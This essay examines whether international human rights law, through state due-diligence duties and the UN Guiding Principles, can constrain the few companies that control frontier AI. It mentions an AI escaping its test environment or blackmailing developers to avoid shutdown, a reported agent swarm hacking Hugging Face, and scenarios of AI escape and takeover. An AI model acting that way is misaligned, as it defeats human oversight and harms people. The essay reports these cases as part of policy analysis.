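# Can human rights law constrain a few companies that control transformative AI?

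## Human rights law, and the worry about who controls AI

Human rights law is the body of treaties, court judgments and custom that limits what governments may do to people and sets out what they owe them. Its drafters had states in mind, but Volker Türk (2026), the UN's most senior human rights official, applied its language to a few private companies in *HRC 63*, his opening statement to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September. He warned that a "handful of men" had almost unlimited power over artificial intelligence, and that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", meaning a risk of extinction or of a collapse from which people could not recover.

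Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave two signs that an AI system is too powerful: it escapes its testing environment, or it blackmails its developers to stop them from switching it off. He asked the countries that host AI companies to agree on red lines, and he wanted independent verification. A week later he published an open letter calling the companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). On 19 November, at the RightsX summit in Geneva, he complained that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, with "virtually no checks" on them (Kitson, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, 2026). When people discuss the chances that AI ends civilisation, Türk said, they should also ask "who decides what chances we take?"

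The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights can investigate, publish and persuade, but he cannot order a company or a state to do anything.

### What human rights law consists of

Human rights law starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it was not binding at first, but many lawyers now regard parts of it as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. In 1966 the Assembly turned the Declaration's contents into two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers life, liberty, fair trial, privacy, free expression and the vote. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living. More than 170 states have joined each.

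The two states that matter most for AI have each ratified only one of the two human rights Covenants. The United States ratified the civil and political Covenant in 1992 but has only signed the economic and social one. China has done the reverse.

A binding treaty is hard law. Soft law consists of standards that states or international bodies have agreed on but that no one is legally required to follow. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international text on companies, are soft law. But later statutes and court rulings often make the wording of soft law binding.

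Expert committees and regional courts supervise the treaties. Each Covenant has a treaty body, a committee of independent experts that reviews states' reports, publishes its reading of the treaty's articles and hears complaints from individuals. It can hear complaints only against states that have accepted the complaints procedure, which neither the United States nor China has done. Türk told the Council that "chronic underfunding" endangered the committees' work. Regional courts are stronger because their judgments bind the states under their jurisdiction. They are the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the Inter-American Court in San José and the African Court in Arusha. None of them has jurisdiction over the United States or China, and Asia has no such court.

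Lawyers sort a state's obligations under all these treaties into three duties. For privacy, the duty to respect means that the police may not read a person's messages without lawful grounds. The duty to protect means that the state must pass and enforce data protection law to stop others, including companies, from reading them. The duty to fulfil means that the state must build what the right needs in practice, such as a data protection authority with enough staff to answer complaints. The duty to protect matters most for concerns about AI companies, because it is how a treaty between governments reaches private conduct.

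### Why it binds states and not companies

Human rights treaties formally bind only their parties, which are states and a few organisations that states have created. A company such as Google cannot become a party. A person who believes that a company has violated a right cannot sue it at the European Court of Human Rights, which hears individuals' cases only against states. The applicant has to argue instead that the government failed to prevent the harm or to provide a remedy for it.

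The historical reason is that the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration had just seen what governments could do with police, prisons and armies. They did not overlook private power entirely, since the preamble calls on "every organ of society" to promote the rights it lists. But they could reasonably assume that a state was stronger than any company on its territory, and that domestic law would deal with a factory that poisoned a river.

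The EU's newer Charter of Fundamental Rights keeps the same structure. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the Charter does not turn every private business decision into a Charter claim, even though data protection, competition and AI statutes apply some of its content to companies. Some national constitutions, such as South Africa's, go further and give rights horizontal effect, which means that one private party can invoke them against another. These constitutions are exceptions, and no leading AI developer has its headquarters in a country that has one.

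So the design rests on a state that is able and willing to control the company.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about how close it is. The companies most likely to build it are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

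Computing capacity is the easiest of their inputs to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That fits Türk's figure. The estimate omits some owners, and it converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, by peak speed, which real workloads may not reach. An error of a few points would still leave the five companies with most of the total.

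But companies can use chips they don't own, and the two best-known developers own very few. The table combines usage estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with supplier information from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and other Epoch work.

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
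| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own data centres |

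The five owners and the five users are eight companies in total, and some rent data centres from others. Anthropic, for instance, agreed in 2026 to rent the entire Colossus 1 data centre from a rival that is now SpaceXAI.

The central estimates in the table add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity in operation at that time at very roughly 16 million, so the five developers would have had a bit under 40% of it. The rest ran recommendation feeds, cloud customers' workloads, smaller developers' models and other uses. This qualifies the "handful of men" description, though perhaps only temporarily. In the newsletter's deliberately naive illustration, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within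 five.

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer can join the leaders, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic relied on chips rented from Amazon and Google.

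Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's own service. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open models lag behind closed ones by finding the day when a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag seems to be longer in hacking skills, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured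 four to seven months for an open model released in June, down from an earlier six to ten months. All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, and the leading companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

These lags are the best argument that the worry is overdone. Three months is a short time, and on some measures there is hardly a gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ahead. A hospital or ministry that dislikes one American supplier's terms can give up a few months of progress and move to a model that no supplier can withdraw. Chinese developers also answer to a different government from American developers, so no single home state (the state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters) controls the whole field.

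But a downloaded model still needs machines to run on. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nor have governments become large owners. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales, for projects that governments outside the United States support, made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, yet Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of those projects. Good models, then, have many suppliers. The very best models, and the computing capacity to serve them to a large population, have few. (Competition authorities measure concentration market by market, and may well reach different answers for each.)

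Open models weaken a dominant supplier, but they also make dangerous abilities available to anyone. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Three scenarios

"Too much power over AI" can mean quite different things, and a legal tool that suits one of them may be useless for another.

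In the dominance scenario, a few companies lawfully own the AI on which most work, public services and information depend. Marciniak describes the result as private governance, in which a company's terms of service and technical choices settle matters that affect the public, and the people affected cannot negotiate. Marciniak sees the greatest risk to rights when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no one can obtain an effective review. For example, if a welfare office runs on one company's model and refusals rise after an update, neither the claimant nor the office may be able to find out why. Marciniak notes that concentration does not in itself violate a right, which makes a legal claim difficult because a claimant has to show more than the company's size.

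In the accident scenario, a developer's AI causes catastrophic harm, perhaps after escaping the developer's control. Smaller cases already exist, such as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked an open-source platform (Citizen Digital, *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). The right most at stake is the right to life. Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened, but a catastrophe may leave no one able to sue or pay compensation. The law would therefore have to apply earlier, based on evidence that experts still dispute.

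In the takeover scenario, a company, its leaders, or a company working with officials use AI to seize power that no one can then take from them. In his November speech, Türk imagined AI cutting off the critical infrastructure of entire countries, "either on its own or in the wrong hands". The second possibility could be part of a takeover, while the first would be an accident. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check. A takeover involving officials is especially difficult for human rights law, because the state that has the duty to protect people is then one of the wrongdoers.

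### Four questions for any legal route

Lawyers have proposed many ways to make companies respect human rights, including due diligence statutes, new treaties and lawsuits. These proposals can be compared by whom they bind, what they require, who enforces them, and whether they still work if the company is stronger than its regulator.

The first example is the civil and political Covenant, which binds the state and requires it, among other things, to protect people from private abuse. Domestic courts enforce the Covenant where domestic law lets them, and a committee of experts comments on the result. The Covenant does little to answer the fourth question, since every step depends on the government.

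A company can be stronger than its regulator without being armed. It may employ most of the engineers who understand the system, be the only one that holds the test results, or supply a service that the government cannot do without for a week. Regulators in banking and pharmaceuticals already face the first two problems, and they cope by demanding data and hiring specialists. The third is harder to fix that way, because a regulator loses its strongest sanction if suspending the company's service would do too much harm, even when the law allows it.

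## What states must do about harmful companies

The leading case on the duty to protect is *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on a student's 1981 disappearance. The court found that men acting under cover of public authority had taken him, but added that Honduras would have been responsible even without that proof. When a private or unidentified person violates a right, the state can still be responsible "because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing the violation or responding to it. Due diligence means the care that a reasonable government would take.

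The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) applies the same rule to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee accepted that the Covenant has no direct horizontal effect, so nobody can invoke it against a company. But a state meets its obligations only if it protects people against harm by "private persons or entities". It may breach the Covenant by permitting that harm, or by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. General comments do not bind states, though courts often follow them.

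### The test, step by step

A claim against a government over a company's conduct has four parts:

1. A private actor harms or threatens a protected right.
2. The state knew of the risk, or ought to have known.
3. Reasonable measures against it were open to the state.
4. The state did not take them.

The right must be one that can apply between private parties. The Committee's examples include privacy, freedom from cruel treatment, and freedom from discrimination in work and housing. Someone who objects to a dominant AI supplier would have to point to a harm such as a refused job or an exposed medical record.

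In right-to-life cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a risk. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights takes a similar approach in its General Comment No. 24 (2017). A state can be responsible for a harm it did not foresee if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to investigate. The committee gives mining and oil as examples of industries whose risks are so well documented that states owe particular care. Biased automated decisions probably belong in that category by now. It is harder to say whether AI catastrophes do, because experts still dispute how likely they are.

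Reasonable measures differ by country. The Inter-American Court declined to list them because the options vary with each state's law and conditions, but it held that having good laws is not enough, since Honduran law already made kidnapping a crime. The economic and social committee gives more concrete examples involving companies. A state can violate its duty by lowering the criteria for approving new medicines, or by exempting certain projects or regions from protective laws. By the same reasoning, a government that waived its testing rules to attract an AI developer could be in breach if foreseeable harm followed.

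The state's failure must also have contributed to the harm. The economic and social committee looks for measures that "could have prevented" the event, and it does not excuse a state because other causes contributed. The Inter-American Court called the wrongdoer's intent irrelevant and said that a violation can be established even if nobody knows who committed it. This makes the law easier to apply to AI, because software agents may do harm that no person intended and no one can trace.

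This is a duty of conduct, not of result. A state must make a serious effort to prevent harm, just as a doctor owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. The Court said expressly that a violation does not in itself prove that the state breached its duty to prevent it. A government that tested models, inspected developers and enforced its rules could suffer an AI disaster without having broken the treaty. This makes the duty realistic, but it also lets a state argue that a modest programme was all anyone could reasonably expect.

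The duty continues after the harm. The state must investigate seriously, without waiting for the victim's family to supply the evidence, although the investigation may fail to find the culprit. Honduras had left the inquiry to its armed forces, which were themselves accused. A government that relied entirely on a developer's own account of a serious AI incident would be open to the same objection. The Human Rights Committee considers that a failure to investigate can itself be a breach, and it expects states to compensate victims and prevent a recurrence.

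In some cases due diligence does not come into it, because the company's conduct counts as the state's own. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, reproduces the three situations that General Comment No. 24 lists:

- the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control, as may happen under a public contract;
- the company exercises governmental authority, usually because a law empowers it to;
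- the state acknowledges the company's conduct and adopts it as its own.

If officials directed a takeover, the company's acts would be violations by the state, but the same officials might control the police and the courts.

### The UN human rights office on AI

In July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) without a vote. The UN human rights office published the report that followed, A/HRC/62/33, on 18 June 2026. It is the office's most direct attempt to work out what due diligence by states means for AI. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* calls the report's central claim conservative: states already owe this duty, and AI only makes it harder to carry out.

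The office traces the duty to two old disputes between states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land in Washington State. The arbitrators held Canada responsible and, in their final award of 1941, set controls on the smelter's operation. The Corfu Channel case began when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. Together the cases supply most of the modern test, under which a state has to control dangerous private activity on its territory and a court can infer from the circumstances what the state knew.

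The newer source of these duties is climate law. In May 2025 the Inter-American Court issued an advisory opinion on the climate emergency that set a standard of "enhanced due diligence", which requires a forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, with independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy. The UN office applies that standard to AI. The International Court of Justice issued its own climate opinion on 23 July 2025. Subedi (2025) argues in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* that this opinion appears to have turned due diligence from a fairly soft principle into a powerful standard. The climate analogy is weaker for the more extreme AI risks. Climate courts could rely on decades of measurement and a settled scientific consensus, and a comparable record exists for discriminatory software but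 not for those risks.

Four features of AI strain the standard, in the office's view:

- **Opacity.** Nobody may be able to explain a system's decision, and the problem grows when several AI agents act on one another's output.
- **Scale.** An automated decision can reach a whole population quickly. If a system wrongly refuses 1% of ten million claims, 100,000 people lose money.
- **Appetite for data.** The systems depend on intrusive collection, and they sometimes act on correlations that have no causal basis.
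- **Fragmented supply chains.** Chip makers, cloud providers, data brokers, labelling contractors and the final users may all be in different countries, and no single state oversees the whole.

The office concludes that these difficulties raise the level of care a state owes, rather than excusing it, because researchers have documented bias and automation errors so thoroughly that no state can credibly claim ignorance.

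It then sorts the work into four functions, beginning with prevention. States should assess a system's effect on human rights from design through daily use, not just once before launch. Public purchasing is a particular gap, because many countries have general requirements for public bodies to assess impacts but no binding standards for buying a private company's AI to run a public service. Where a government cannot adequately assess or reduce the risk, the office invokes the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. Sometimes the only way to comply is not to use the system.

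The second function, regulating business, is the one that applies to frontier developers. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers as the businesses states should regulate. In higher-risk settings, the supervisory authority should have powers to investigate and enforce, including by demanding independent audits. OHCHR points to the EU's AI Act and corporate due diligence directive and South Korea's AI Basic Act as emerging models, though they differ a good deal.

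Of the other two functions, one covers remedies and the other covers participation and international cooperation. On remedies, the office objects to complaint procedures with non-binding outcomes and to companies using trade secrets to withhold evidence from claimants. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists among the recommendations a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and an end to excessive claims of trade secrecy. The office treats participation as a legal obligation under Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to take part in public affairs.

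In García Salamanca's reading, foreseeability and precaution together shift the burden of proof, so that a state would have to show that a system is safe. That would be a large change, but the office cannot make it, because only a court or a treaty committee could impose such a burden on a government in an actual case. The precautionary passages also concentrate on governments' own use of AI in policing, borders, welfare and the military. A model that escaped during testing could cause harm before any government had bought it.

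García Salamanca mainly criticizes the office for proposing no solution when a state lacks the will or skill to do any of this. The report ends by offering the office's advisory services and includes no binding way to secure compliance.

The Human Rights Council could have started to fill that gap in the autumn. In September, Türk's open letter had asked states and companies to "mobilise urgently" to govern frontier models (AFP, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, The New Indian Express, 2026). On 6 October the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution on AI alone. It calls on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. Yuval Shany, a former member of the Human Rights Committee, welcomed it in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* but thought it fell short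 in several ways. The resolution passed without a vote, which can hide disagreement. When the Council adopted an AI resolution by consensus in 2023, China and India disassociated themselves from it, according to the Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. The US ambassador welcomed the 2023 text, but in February 2025 the United States announced it would stop participating in the Council.

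### Harm in another country

Most people who use American or Chinese AI live in other countries. The most contested part of the duty to protect is whether a company's home state owes these users anything.

It is generally accepted that a home state may regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, within limits, but whether it must do so is disputed. The Guiding Principles of 2011 took the position that human rights law generally neither requires nor prohibits such regulation. In 2017 the economic and social committee went further, saying in General Comment No. 24 that states must take steps to prevent and redress abuses abroad by companies they can control, especially where victims have no effective remedy in the country where the harm occurs. This covers any company that is incorporated under the state's law or has its legal seat, central administration or principal place of business there.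 The state should also require the company to use its influence over subsidiaries, suppliers and other business partners.

The committee had three main arguments. The economic and social Covenant has no general clause limiting it to a state's own territory. UN members have pledged in the Charter to act together for human rights everywhere. And customary law, since the Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel cases, forbids states from letting their territory be used to damage other states. The committee's condition was that the home state must respect the sovereignty of the country where the harm occurs.

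The civil and political Covenant is less helpful, because under Article 2 each party owes the rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this to mean that a person must meet both conditions. The Human Rights Committee requires only one, so it extends protection to anyone within a state's "power or effective control", even abroad. But that test fits a prisoner at a state's overseas military base much better than a foreign customer of one of its companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Responsibilities to Regulate and Adjudicate Corporate Activities* concludes that the duty to regulate companies, as the Committee describes it, clearly protects at least people within the state's own territory or jurisdiction. The Committee has since claimed that the duty extends further where lives are at stake.

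AI may strengthen the case for home-state duties. When a mining company's subsidiary poisons a river abroad, the digging and dumping also happen abroad. A frontier developer usually trains, tests, releases and updates its model at home, and only the effects cross the border, which makes its case more like the smelter's than the mine's. The Inter-American Court accepted a version of this argument for environmental damage in a 2017 advisory opinion, finding that people abroad can fall within a state's jurisdiction if it controls the activity that harms them. However, no court has to extend that reasoning to software, and the precedents concern physical damage, which is a different kind of injury from a discriminatory refusal of credit.

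### What the United States and China have accepted

| Treaty | United States | China | Can another state complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political Covenant | ratified 1992 | signed 1998, not ratified | against the United States only |
| Economic and social Covenant | signed 1977, not ratified | ratified 2001 | against neither |
| Convention against racial discrimination | ratified 1994 | joined 1981 | against both |
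| Convention on the Rights of the Child | signed 1995, not ratified | ratified 1992 | against neither |

The treaty that has produced the clearest home-state duty binds China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. A state that has only signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose, but it does not have to carry it out.

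The United States joined the civil and political Covenant with many conditions. President Carter signed it in 1977, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1992) recommended approval with five reservations, five understandings, four declarations and a proviso. The reservations protect American law on free speech, the death penalty and criminal punishment. Three of the other conditions matter more for AI companies.

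Under one of the declarations, Articles 1 to 27 are "not self-executing", which means that American courts will not apply them until Congress passes a statute, so a person harmed by an AI company cannot simply rely on the Covenant in a US court. One of the understandings leaves matters within the jurisdiction of state and local governments largely to them. Under the proviso, the Covenant never requires legislation that the US Constitution prohibits "as interpreted by the United States". If a court struck down a disclosure rule for AI developers on free speech grounds, the government could answer that the Covenant had never required one.

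In the Human Rights Committee's view, none of this cancels the international obligation. The Committee does not insist that national courts apply the Covenant directly, but it does require national law to meet the Covenant's standards in every part of a federal state, and it does not accept economic or political considerations as an excuse. The US Constitution, however, generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence, as the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989).

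In a statement attached to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, China tied the right to form and join trade unions to Chinese law.

Neither country has accepted individual complaints to the treaty committees, so other routes matter more. People can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States, which belongs to the Organization of American States, even though the Inter-American Court has no jurisdiction there. In 2011 the Commission found that the United States had failed to act with due diligence to protect Jessica Lenahan and her three daughters from her estranged husband. Colorado police had not enforced her restraining order against him, and the girls died after he abducted them. The Commission thus held the United States responsible for failing to control a private wrongdoer, but it could only make recommendations, and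 the US government does not regard the declaration the Commission applied as binding.

No body like the Commission covers China. The Human Rights Council appoints independent experts who can write to any government and to companies, but they cannot compel an answer.

States could complain about each other. The United States has accepted this procedure under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the Human Rights Committee has urged governments not to treat such a complaint as an unfriendly act. No state used the procedure in its first 45 years. The racial discrimination convention has a compulsory version, which several governments have used since 2018. It leads to a conciliation commission that issues recommendations.

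### A refused claim in Ghana

Suppose Ghana's welfare ministry uses an American developer's model to run its cash payments, and the country's banks and large employers use the same model. This is the dominance scenario, and everything so far is lawful. Then the developer updates the model, and refusals rise among applicants from one ethnic group. The ministry cannot explain why, and the developer says its test results are trade secrets.

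The claimant's best case is against Ghana. The ministry's refusals are the state's own acts, so they fall under the duty to respect. If a bank refuses a loan in the same way, the duty to protect and its four-part test apply. Ghana has ratified both Covenants and allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, so a claimant who lost in the Ghanaian courts could take the case to the Committee. The claimant could argue that discrimination by AI systems was foreseeable, and that Ghana should have demanded an independent assessment, access for auditors and review by a human official before it signed the contract.

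Ghana might reply that the supplier offers everyone the same terms and that no better ones were available. But if the ministry could have run a slightly older open-weight model on machines it controlled and tested, Ghana failed to take a reasonable measure. The defence is stronger if there was no workable substitute. Under any duty of reasonable effort, the more a country depends on a company, the fewer measures are open to it and the less the law can demand. The UN office's precautionary rule avoids some of this problem for countries that are not yet dependent, because the breach occurs when a ministry adopts a system it cannot assess.

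The claimant has almost no legal recourse against the United States. They are not on American territory or under American control, and the United States never ratified the Covenant, which contains the right to social security. Ghana could bring a complaint under the racial discrimination convention, arguing that the United States had failed to restrain the developer. But it would be accusing the government of the country that supplies its payment system, and would obtain at most a recommendation. Ghana also could not readily take a Trail Smelter argument to the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of that court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

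Yet the United States could do the most. It could require developers to test for discrimination in the countries where they sell, give notice of major updates, and share their results with foreign regulators. None of these measures would intrude on Ghana's sovereignty, and a US regulator could enforce them with ordinary fines.

If the ministry had chosen a Chinese developer, the developer's home state would have a greater duty to act. China has ratified the economic and social Covenant, so under General Comment No. 24 it would have to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm in Ghana. The claimant could not bring a complaint against China, but the committee could raise the matter when it next reviewed China's periodic report.

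## What companies are expected to do: the UN Guiding Principles

In the Ghanaian example, the developer has its own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whatever the two governments do. Governments had rejected a 2003 draft that would have bound companies directly. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, then spent six years preparing the Guiding Principles as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011.

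Ruggie arranged the 31 principles in three pillars. The state duty to protect restates what governments already owe under human rights law. The corporate responsibility to respect is the expectation that companies avoid harming human rights and deal with the harm they are involved in. Access to remedy means that people harmed by a company can get redress from courts, regulators or complaint procedures.

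The Principles are soft law, so no court can punish a company merely for ignoring the corporate pillar. But *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide the UN human rights office wrote in collaboration with Ruggie, says that the responsibility is not optional. According to the guide, the expectation applies even to companies that decline to adopt it, and investors, permit authorities and job applicants may hold a failure against a company. Letnar Cernic (2025) goes further, arguing that the Principles have become the central binding instrument in the field, which victims use to press their claims. That is a loose use of "binding", although several countries have written parts of the corporate pillar into statute.

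### Policy, due diligence and remedy

The responsibility covers all internationally recognised human rights, which include at least those in the Universal Declaration, the two Covenants and the core international labour standards. It does not depend on what the home state has ratified, so an American developer should respect the right to social security even though the United States has not ratified the Covenant that protects it. Good works do not offset harm to people's rights, so a developer whose model speeds up cancer research has the same responsibility to the people the model harms.

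A company should start with a public policy statement approved by its most senior leaders. According to the United Nations commentary on the Principles, this policy should also shape staff incentives, purchasing and lobbying. An AI developer would fall short if it published such a statement but tied managers' pay to release dates or lobbied against safety tests.

Then comes human rights due diligence, which is a continuing process with four steps:

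1. Identify the harm that the company is doing or might do, with help from experts and from the people at risk.
2. Act on the findings, which includes giving someone the authority and the budget to do so.
3. Track whether the action works, using numbers as well as the accounts of those affected.
4. Tell the outside world about it, through formal reports if the possible harm is severe.

Human rights due diligence covers risks to people. A company can include it in its ordinary risk management but has to keep these risks separate from risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits and bad press. The company should start as early as possible in a new activity and repeat the work before big decisions such as a product launch. For an AI developer, that would mean an assessment before a large training run, before release, and before each major update.

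Finally, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should help repair it. Repair can mean an apology, compensation, restoring what someone lost or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. The company should also run or join a complaints procedure that people know about and trust, and it should not use the procedure to keep them out of court. The United Nations guide warns that complaint numbers are hard to interpret. A fall may mean that the company has learned from its mistakes or that people have given up on the procedure.

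### Causing harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it

How much a company has to do depends on how it is involved. The UN examples in the table come from the 2012 guide, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Involvement | UN example | AI example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A factory is the main polluter of a town's drinking water | A developer's agent breaks into hospital records without anyone telling it to | Stop, and repair the harm |
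| Contributes to it | An internet firm gives user data to a government, which prosecutes dissidents with it | A developer sells an unfiltered image generator, knowing what some users do with it | Stop its own part, press the others involved, and help to repair the harm |
| Is directly linked to it | Clinics use medical scans to find and abort female foetuses | A bank breaks the developer's terms and uses a well-tested model to reject one ethnic group | Press the business partner to stop; repair is voluntary |

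A company is expected to help victims if it contributed to the harm, but not if it was only linked to it. The distinction is hard to draw for AI, where a user nearly always comes between the model and the victim. But a company's "activities" include its omissions, so a developer that skipped an obvious safeguard could be contributing. In two of the guide's three examples of mere linkage, the business partner had broken standards it had agreed with the company. A developer that never set any standards would find it harder to claim that it was only linked.

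Leverage is the ability to change someone else's wrongful conduct. A company should use any leverage it has and try to build it if it has none, for instance by working with others. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has a great deal of leverage because it can refuse requests or close accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of that leverage once someone downloads them, so it has to do nearly all of its due diligence beforehand.

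Customers can also have leverage over developers. But the Principles make an allowance for "crucial" relationships, which supply something essential that has no reasonable alternative source. A bank that depends on a developer in this way may stay with it for a while despite the harm, provided that the bank keeps trying to reduce the harm and accepts the consequences of staying. The worse the abuse, the sooner the bank should expect change. This allowance is realistic, but it matters for the dominance scenario because it is widest when a supplier is hardest to replace.

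### Ranking three harms

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and has found three possible harms that it cannot deal with all at once. People could use the model to make abusive fake images of thousands of others. Employers could use it to replace a large part of their workforce. There is also a small chance that it would help someone start a pandemic.

Under Principle 24, a company should first address the most severe harm, or harm that would become irreparable if the company delayed. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring victims to their situation before the harm). A harm can be severe on one of these elements alone. Money counts as repair only to the extent that it restores victims to their earlier situation.

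| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone undo it? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with starting a pandemic | Death | Perhaps millions | No | First |
| Abusive fake images | Grave damage to privacy and dignity | Thousands | Partly, though copies keep circulating | Probably second |
| Mass job loss | Lost income, worse where welfare is thin | Perhaps millions | Largely, if new work or support comes soon | Probably third |

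The pandemic takes priority even though it is the least likely of the three harms. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is one in ten million and it would kill ten million people. A manager who multiplied the two figures would get one expected death, and might well put the fake images first. The UN human rights office rejects that reasoning because, in its view, a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm less priority.

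The order of the other two is less certain. Job losses affect more people, but the images harm each victim more severely and the damage is harder to undo. The Principles do not specify how to weigh these factors against each other. Under the UN guide, companies should consider vulnerable groups, which favours ranking the images higher if most of the victims are women and children. Lawful automation also may not harm a human right at all, because the right to work protects people against unfair dismissal but does not guarantee anyone a particular job.

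This ranking only sets the order of work. The developer remains responsible for all three harms, and a company with billions in revenue can hardly claim that its work on pathogens left it no staff to filter images.

### Where the severity rule gives no answer

The rule can be applied without a probability, which is useful when nobody has one, but it also sets no minimum probability. Almost any capable model has some chance of helping someone make a weapon, as does a good microbiology library. If any chance above zero puts the pandemic first, the rule puts it first for every model and cannot separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. The rule also does not specify how much work on the pandemic is enough before the developer moves on, or how to rank two catastrophes of unknown likelihood, such as a pandemic and a cyberattack that cuts off a continent's electricity.

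UN bodies differ somewhat on how much likelihood should count when companies decide which risks to address first. Under the 2012 guide, probability may help set the order "in some circumstances". The UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights*, a leaflet from the UN's voluntary network for companies, advises firms to rank technology risks by severity and likelihood together. A developer could cite UN guidance for either approach.

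The other difficulty is identifying the victims. An assessment should establish the "specific impacts on specific people", and the company should consult those people directly. But nobody can name the people who would die in a hypothetical pandemic. A worker who loses a job to automation may never learn which company's model was involved, and a woman whose face appears in a fake image may never have heard of the product used to make it. When direct consultation is impossible, the Principles let a company consult independent experts and rights defenders instead. This is a decent substitute for fake images, because some organisations work with victims every day. For a pandemic, it means asking biosecurity specialists, which a developer's safety team would probably do anyway.

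### Comparison with frontier safety frameworks

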